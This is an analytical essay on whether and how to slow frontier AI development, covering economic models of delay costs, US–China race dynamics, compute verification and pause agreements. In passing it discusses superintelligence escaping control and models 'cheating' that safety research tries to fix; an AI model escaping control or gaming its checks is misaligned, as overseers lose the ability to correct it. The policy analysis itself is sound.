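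Progress in capabilities may matter more for safety if AI does the safety research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety and significantly outperformed two human researchers. If models keep getting much better at safety research as their capabilities improve, slowing capabilities also slows safety research.

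That would change the best time to slow down. The AI Futures Project most wants to slow down late in the takeoff, because the risks are greater then and smarter AI can do more with each month. In Gan's policies, safety work comes early, and substantial cuts to capability research mostly do too, because an early delay postpones everything that follows. His main case assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. For the balance between safety and customers to shift toward safety over the period, safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive. One experiment on one problem can't show that this will happen, but a threefold improvement isn't hard to imagine if AI makes capability research ten times as fast.

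Other safety work needs time more than it needs better models. *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists better interpretability and automated alignment research, but also an industry of experienced outside auditors and ways to govern superintelligence. More computing power will not train auditors much faster. Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn at the starting allocation needs no dedicated computing power. If the true share were nine tenths, capability research would be the better source of computing power in every case, because slowing it would give researchers more time for the learning that needs none.

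### Capability spillovers

Some safety research also makes models more capable, which reduces the time a slowdown gains. The AI Futures Project considers a rule under which a company would use 70% of its computing power for outside customers, 25% for safety and 5% for capability research. It assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research would.

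In Gan's formula, cutting the share of capability research from 50% to 5% delays the end of the 18-month period by about 15 months. If even a fifth of the safety work also helps capabilities, the effective share rises to 10% and the delay falls by a third, to about 10 months.

Spillovers also make it hard to choose a policy in advance. Gan tests 13 possible versions of how safety research works and looks for a fixed division of computing power that does well in all of them. Without spillovers, a regulator's wrong guess about the rest adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the lower cost to customers. With spillovers, it adds up to 5.9 points if the freed chips can serve customers at the end. Learning whether safety work advances capabilities would eliminate that added risk, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

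The AI Futures Project would deal with spillovers by making companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for it and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would probably keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, so the results might apply less well to frontier models. The group suggests starting with about 5% of computing power for this research and raising the share to 25% only if the work advances safety much more than capabilities.

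### What would settle the question

Some of the disputed numbers can be measured now. Embedded evaluators could use Anthropic's 14-day wait to compare the speed of capability research before and after staff may use the new model. That would show how much each model speeds up work on the next, and so how much time a longer wait would gain. One company's results might not apply to others, but they would be better evidence than another run of the same forecasting model.

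Companies would also have to keep better records of how they use computing power. Gan reports that Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool and bases its estimate of the share of research computing that goes to safety, about 6%, on rough labels from a single week. A regulator would need to know how companies use computing power now to enforce a minimum for safety, or to decide whether to take it from customers or researchers. A trial of the publication rule would help measure how much safety research improves capabilities, since rivals and auditors could see which results did so.

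It is hardest to measure how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can test whether a method developed on one model still works on a stronger one, and measure how quickly they fix known kinds of cheating. If methods kept failing on each new model, there would be reason to slow down much more, or to stop. Amodei's extra year or two would look more likely to be enough if they kept working. But nobody can observe how often a superintelligence escapes control and then adjust the estimate, and success against known failures may be weak evidence about undiscovered ones.

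## What a slowdown costs in benefits delayed or lost

Even a slowdown that made AI much safer would make people wait longer for whatever good advanced AI can do, and some of them would die first. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and at that rate about 21 million people would die during the delay. Nobody knows how many of them AI could have saved, but opponents of delay think the number is large.

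Amodei wants to slow AI development even though he believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk (a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster), because without it everyone alive today will eventually die. Bostrom makes a similar argument and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. This is a good reply to people who would never build superintelligence, but a weaker one to people who want to wait, because, as Bostrom acknowledges, a patient may sensibly postpone an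 operation if a better surgeon is on the way.

### Which benefits would arrive later

Most proposals for slowing AI, including MIRI's draft treaty and Amodei's waiting period, would leave existing models in use. Doctors could still use them to read scans, and chemists could still use them to look for drugs. People would probably keep finding better uses for them for years. A slowdown would therefore delay or prevent only the benefits that need more capable models, though customers would also lose out if companies moved computing power away from serving them, as in Gan's model.

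Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Even so, slowing AI can still delay treatment. If a cure takes ten years to get from discovery to patients, discovering it a year late means patients get it a year late. Patients lose nothing only when something else would have held the treatment back anyway, for example if researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test.

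Progress with existing models can also reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Most people alive could then expect to live decades longer, and it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become very safe. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

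### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI is in use, and each year of use carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use the AI before stopping.

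If today's consumption is 1, consumption after *T* years is *c* = *e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. One more year of AI has

- an expected cost of *δ* × *u*(*c*), because everyone may lose their life, and
- an expected benefit of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from a little extra consumption.

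Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the benefit is greater than the cost. Dividing both by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the rule

*δ* × *v*(*c*) < *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 in the United States today, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

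Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year, compared with 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, and an extinction risk of 1% a year. Let *v* be the value people place on their lives relative to extra consumption, and suppose it starts at 6. The expected loss from the risk is then 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should use the AI. But *v* rises as people get richer, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the growth.

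How long this takes depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises, which economists describe with a coefficient, *γ*. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

With logarithmic utility, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. *v* reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 4 / 0.10 = 40 years, and the chance of extinction over 40 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.

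With a coefficient of 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c* and *v* = 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Consumption reaches that level in 4.5 years, during which the chance of extinction is about 4%. Both calculations match Jones's published results.

| Coefficient | Consumption when society should stop | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
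| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

### Why the answer moves so far

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, well-being can never exceed 7, and it is already 6. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so people have little to gain by gambling.

Jones shows this with a second model, in which society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, a society with a coefficient just above 1 should accept a 93% chance of extinction in exchange. With a coefficient of 2, it should accept a 7% chance, and with a coefficient of 3, less than 3%. Jones finds the willingness to gamble nearly everything unappealing, and notes that many economists prefer coefficients above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar drop in acceptable risk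 when the coefficient rises above 1, using a model in which the danger increases as consumption grows.

The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, then 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%, and society should never start, whatever the coefficient. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody can measure annual extinction risk well enough to tell which is right. So people who accept the model can still disagree about whether to stop today or carry on for 40 years.

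The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Suppose AI halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, and also brings 10% growth. With a coefficient of 2, the acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and they directly offset the years people would lose to extinction. The economic case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

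Jones's main results compare using AI with not using it. They leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he says this may be the best course. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in 2025, found that some pause was best in certain cases.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom models the effect of delaying superintelligence, but only on people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to those 40, the limit falls to 33%.

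These limits apply when the only choice is between launching now and never launching. When safety work can reduce the danger, waiting is often better. The table shows the optimal wait before launch in Bostrom's basic model. A rate of 10% a year means that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Risk if launched today | Safety progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
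| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting makes sense as long as the risk removed by another year of waiting outweighs the deaths caused by the delay. There is little reason to wait if safety research is making no progress, unless the danger is extreme, and a short wait is enough if research is progressing very quickly.

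However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying every year, which means 2.5% die annually. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day puts the real share at about 0.8%, because much of the world's population is young. With 0.8% in the same formula, the recommended wait for a 20% risk and 10% progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, since people alive today will die at higher rates as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

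In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. This is an argument against halting now, but he assumes the speedup and has no evidence for its size.

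Delay also harms some people more than others. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong, and the old and sick are less able to wait for the risk to fall. Young, healthy people have more to lose and more reason to wait. Bostrom concludes that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should move faster.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, calls the paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65, so his objection doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Someone who cares only about people now alive can still want a slowdown if they think the danger is high and safety research can reduce it.

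### When standing still is dangerous

A slowdown might even increase the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. The argument starts from risk that builds up over time, which Gan also calls state risk. If the world takes 20 years to get through a stage with an extinction risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 4%. Getting through it in 10 years reduces the total to about 2%.

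Stopping altogether is the worst policy in this model. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and that chance falls toward zero over longer periods. Humanity survives in the long run only if it reaches a stage where the yearly risk keeps shrinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to help, because richer people should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. A 2025 version of their paper concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

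The benefit of going faster can be small. In one example, humanity starts with about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also changes if the danger comes from developing a new technology. Gan calls this step risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it transition risk. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each stage, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(*ζ* − 1). The total stays the same if *ζ* is 1 and doubles if *ζ* is 2. Advocates of slowing AI believe, in effect, that *ζ* is above 1, because developers in a hurry skip tests and safety researchers fall behind.

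Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. In their more optimistic results, they assume that governments choose safety policy well, and they warn that bad policy could reverse the conclusion. A commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that countries that fear conquest may spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are, which is a reason to expect bad policy.

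Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas most proposals for AI would slow capabilities and let safety research continue. They acknowledge that treating technologies differently can reduce risk by more than changing the overall speed. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to halt technology permanently at a dangerous stage, but a much weaker objection to delaying the next model while researchers study the current one.

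### How much safer would a delay have to make AI?

Advocates of slowing reply that extinction would eliminate all the benefits, while a delay would only postpone them for most people. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction enough, and the reduction needed can be roughly calculated.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of a world population of 8 billion. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, an assumption that favors hurrying, a one-year delay would let that many people die. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points.

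Jones's second model can also be used to estimate the loss from slower growth. It discounts future well-being by 2% a year and assumes annual growth of 10% with AI and 2% without. Delaying the faster growth by a year reduces total expected well-being by about 0.7% with logarithmic utility, or 0.2% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

| Length of delay | Deaths worldwide in that time | Break-even cut in extinction risk, counting deaths only | Counting slower growth as well |
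|---|---|---|---|
| 126 days | 21 million | 0.27 percentage points | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.78 | 0.97 to 1.5 |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.9 | 4.8 to 7.3 |

Whether a delay can meet this standard depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a one-year delay has to remove 10% to 15% of that risk. This seems achievable if Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A five-year delay has to remove between half and three quarters of the risk. If the chance of extinction is only 1%, a one-year delay is barely worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

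The break-even figures would be lower if AI prevented only some deaths, but they exclude the suffering that better medicine would relieve. They are also based on the delay ending on time, and even a modest chance of a permanent ban would considerably increase the expected loss of benefits.

### Future generations

A short delay seems much less harmful if we count people who have not been born yet. Those who die during it are a tiny share of everyone who might ever live, and future people will benefit from AI whether it arrives in 2030 or 2031, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. On this view, the main harm of waiting a year is another year of exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

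*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns this into a rule that deployment should wait until another year of safety work would raise the odds of survival by less than a year of other dangers would lower them. If those dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the break-even figure for people alive today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined. Those threats count against delay because superintelligence could help protect people from them.

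Jones seems to reach the opposite result. When he gives much more weight to the future and assumes AI doubles life expectancy, he finds that society should accept a risk of over 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. But he is again comparing AI now with no AI ever, and a one-year delay would deprive hardly any of them of those longer lives. Caring about future generations can therefore be a reason both to build superintelligence eventually and to wait until it is safer.

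### What would settle the question

Better evidence about medicine would do the most to improve estimates of the harm from delay. Drug companies could measure how much faster they find useful treatments with the newest models than with year-old ones, and count the promising drugs already waiting for trials. If the newest models speed up discovery a lot and there is room in trials for more drugs, a delay would lead to many deaths. If trials are the bottleneck, governments could save many of the same people by expanding trial capacity during a slowdown.

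The benefit of delay depends on how much risk a year of safety research removes, which is harder to measure, but a rough estimate is enough. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and cares only about people alive today needs to know only whether a year's work removes clearly more or clearly less than about an eighth of that risk.

Even perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement. Economists can study how people trade money against the risk of death, but these choices involve small risks to one person, and people may feel differently about risking everyone at once. In Jones's models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they should accept less risk than is optimal in his models.

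## Whether a slowdown can hold against rivals

A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind a rival without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is why companies and countries acting in good faith move faster than any of them considers wise. How hard it is to escape this situation depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

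### The incentive to race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two countries that can each race toward superintelligence or pause. A country that pauses takes full precautions, which make its AI safe but slow its development. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, though anyone can rerun the model with other numbers.

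Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both countries the same amount, *C*. Suppose the countries are evenly matched and *C* is 1, so a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. A country that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. The paper's formulas give these payoffs, with country A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
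|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Countries A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and each gets 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. If only one pauses, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the country still racing usually wins.

The best choice changes as *C* grows:

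| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Below about 1.6, no promise to pause is believable, and above about 8.9, nobody needs one. In between, as in Grace's game, each country would keep to a joint pause but not start one alone, so they need some way to trust each other. These thresholds depend on the size of the prize. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

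In this model, people should want their own country to pause even if its rival races, as long as they think human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning the race safely is good. But governments act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes as signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously. Much of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since dismissed the warnings as hoaxes.

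### Companies have a government above them

Companies have more reason to race than this model suggests, because their shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Pausing alone would also be expensive. The Information, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, estimates that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years. There are also more than two frontier companies, and Roussel and colleagues expect a joint pause to be harder with more players.

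A government can make every company in its territory slow down at once. Each company can then be careful without having to trust the others or losing customers to a domestic rival. A private agreement to do the same might break competition law. No authority can make both the United States and China slow down, so most of the serious argument about rivals is about China.

### How far behind is China?

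From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. A newer Epoch AI figure, an average of four months since January 2026, compares models that anyone can download with closed ones. The best downloadable models are Chinese, but the figure is still only a rough guide to how far China trails.

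Other estimates from 2026 differ. In April the US government's testing center put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that most of that lead might be gone. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

By December some observers thought the gap between American and Chinese models was widening again. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), cites an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Kimi ranks twelfth on that index. It ranked fourth before the firm added harder software and research tasks in late October, so much of its fall came from the new test. Raschka (2026),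 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long downloadable models take to match earlier frontier scores and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A model three months behind can still score far lower if frontier scores rose a lot in that time.

Two American policies are meant to keep China behind. Export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, which slows their own research. The government and the AI companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think distillation was the only reason the gap had narrowed, and 祁 attributes much of the narrowing to efficient algorithms and training. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are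 under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the two policies together could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### What the lead would allow

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that Americans should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, data and researchers. The rest comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If the American frontier stopped moving, China would soon have little left to copy.

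Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. Let *u* be the ratio of copied progress to homegrown progress at the moment the leader stops, where copying includes learning from published research. A follower that had been keeping pace then catches up after

lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* months.

The formula treats the speed of homegrown research as constant. It gives these times for three of the estimates of China's lag:

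| Lead when the leader stops | Follower copies nothing | Half its progress comes from copying | 80% comes from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan's main example uses a six-month lead and a copying share of 81%, but he derived that share from the AI Futures Project's guess that the follower would take about 12 months to catch up, so it adds no support to the guess.

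Even so, the table is useful for judging particular proposals. A 60-day waiting period, which might delay superintelligence by about four months, looks safe with a seven-month lead. With a three-month lead, it is safe only if roughly half of China's progress comes from copying. A two-year halt by the United States alone would use up any of these leads.

In Gan's model, slowing down is less risky than stopping, because the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps moving faster than the follower's own research. In his example, that research moves at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what tighter chip controls might do, extends the longest safe pause from 12 months to 13.4. Halving the rate of copying extends it to 15.2 months, which is a reason to favor better security at American companies. Gan does not estimate what either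 policy would cost or whether it would work.

A large lead also changes the incentives in Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and the loss from a catastrophe is 2. If the follower races, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, because it would probably win even if it paused. The follower keeps racing unless the loss exceeds about 3.6, above which it does better to pause too. If the countries were evenly matched, the loss would have to reach 8.9 before both were sure to pause.

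### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

How much a pause reduces the risk depends on what happens after the first country builds AI that surpasses top experts. In Gan's main case, that country ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other country's. A 12-month American pause spent on safety research then lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the other country instead goes on to build its own dangerous AI, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

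These percentages come from the same deliberately pessimistic scenario that Gan uses elsewhere, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages themselves. In that scenario, the main problem is the follower's safety research. If China adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, the risk after an American pause would fall to 47%. An American government that wanted to pause alone would therefore have good reason to publish whatever its researchers learned about safety.

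Gan also finds that some domestic rules could make things worse. Requiring researchers to use models that are several months old lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's AI from 75% to 68% when there is no foreign rival, but raises the global chance from 80% to 87% when a rival is racing. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up while both countries have very capable AI. Amodei's waiting period is a rule of this kind. This problem would be much less worrying if the total delay stayed well within the lead, but it is a reason not to keep lengthening the wait without an agreement with China.

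### Checking an agreement

An agreement would give both countries more time. In Gan's main case, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% from a pause of the same length by the US alone. But a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the chance falls to 7%. It is still 79%, however, if the follower later completes its own development.

Each country would need to know that the other was keeping its word. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Checks could work roughly like this:

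1. Manufacturers enter each advanced chip in a shared registry, and sellers verify who buys it and where it goes.
2. Each country declares its data centers, and inspectors compare the chips there with the registry.
3. Companies carry out large training runs only in audited data centers, where inspectors can examine the computing logs.
4. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for chips and data centers that nobody declared.

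The chips could enforce some limits themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that stop after a set amount of computation, need a license to keep running, or work only within a fixed group. Governments might also hold keys to each other's data centers, so that either could halt training by withholding its key. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom founded PauseAI, concede that some of the hardware is not ready. Because better algorithms need less computation, they would have experts lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of ability with less computation than before.

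Inspectors would still have to tell training apart from serving customers. They could do this by reading the logs, provided nobody had falsified them, but a company might not want foreign inspectors near its trade secrets, and a government might not want them near its military systems.

### Why cheating gets easier

Detecting cheating is useful only if the other country still has time to respond. Gan argues that this time shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey the agreement. Their models stay the same, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret program that starts later can catch up faster.

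In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If inspections would uncover a secret program an average of *m* times a month, the chance that they catch it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). These inspections lower each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since a country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, it will accept an *m* of at most about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of catching the program.

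At the start of the pause a secret program by the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If computing power doubles every six months, the time falls like this:

| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
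| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.9 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so it would need terms that sustain cooperation for longer.

Several changes would make cooperation last longer. If inspections cost half as much, it holds until month 31.8. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, it holds until month 25.5, because cooperating becomes safer and therefore more valuable. But if the honest country needs two months to restart its program, the limit falls to month 10.9. A cap on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their measures, should help more than any of these changes if both countries obey it, because growing computing power causes the problem.

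The date is much less reliable than the reason for it. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration. When he replaces the game's risks with those of his own pessimistic scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know it. If catastrophe is much less likely and the cost of inspections stays at its original level, the agreement lasts only a few days because the countries gain too little from it.

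The example also treats a country as having lost once a secret program passes its frozen models. But in the simulation the example is based on, the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first. If a temporary lead would not let the follower do anything decisive, the agreement could last longer. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. A government that feared even one success would want far more inspections than Gan's countries are willing to pay for.

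A slowdown would be even harder to sustain in a closer race. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and no agreement would hold unless inspections became cheaper. This favors negotiating while the American lead is large, but China might not want to freeze its position as the weaker country. When Gan assumes that the leader expects to get 60% of the control that comes from a contested race, instead of half, cooperation ends in month 2.9 because the follower has too little to gain.

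### The nuclear precedent

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors, and in 1991 they signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which had detailed limits and checks. A US assessment of START's verification, cited by Gan, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having time to respond. An AI agreement would need all three.

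*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how countries have left, violated or stayed out of arms control treaties. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last successor to START, before the treaty expired. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. North Korea withdrew from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Several countries violated the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, before Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

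Many of these arms control agreements still lasted a decade or more, which would be a very long pause for AI. The larger difference is that cheating could achieve more with AI. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, a few hidden missiles changed little. A secret AI program could matter far more if it led to recursive self-improvement, so inspectors would have to find it early. Chips also have many profitable uses that missiles lack, so companies would object more strongly to limits on them.

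### Surveillance, power and a pause that never ends

A long halt might require more and more surveillance. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years. Inspectors who started with large data centers would then have to search offices and homes. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms would prevent this, but the authorities would then have to watch what researchers discuss and publish.

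Enforcement also concentrates power. Whoever issues chip licenses could use them against political opponents or commercial rivals. If a government kept one advanced project going while it stopped everyone else, its leaders would control the most powerful AI in the country. Finke raises a similar problem with a global AI project, which could become powerful compared with the countries that created it.

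A pause can also outlast its purpose. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear plants, and then decided to close all its nuclear plants. The officials who enforce a pause, and workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, would have reasons to keep it even if AI became safe. Scientists quickly lifted their 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but they had agreed on rules for continuing the work, and nobody has equivalent rules for superintelligence.

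An agency that enforces a halt could become dangerously powerful, even though an uncontrolled race could also concentrate power, as MIRI argues. Splitting the agency's powers would help. For example, one body could count chips while another decided on licenses, and courts in each country could review both. Governments could also avoid most of the surveillance by accepting a shorter pause, since the most intrusive measures become necessary only after algorithms have improved for several years.

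### How an agreement could end

None of the eight sets of treaties Finke examined specifies conditions under which the whole agreement ends because it has done its job. They mostly say how a country may leave. Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit on AI:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Does it track the real danger? | Is it easy to verify? | Does it preserve national sovereignty? |
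|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the problem they identify is real. An end date is easy to check, but reaching it wouldn't show that AI is safe, and companies could prepare for a sudden restart as it approached. A period without incidents might only mean that existing models are safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety is the best condition in principle, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

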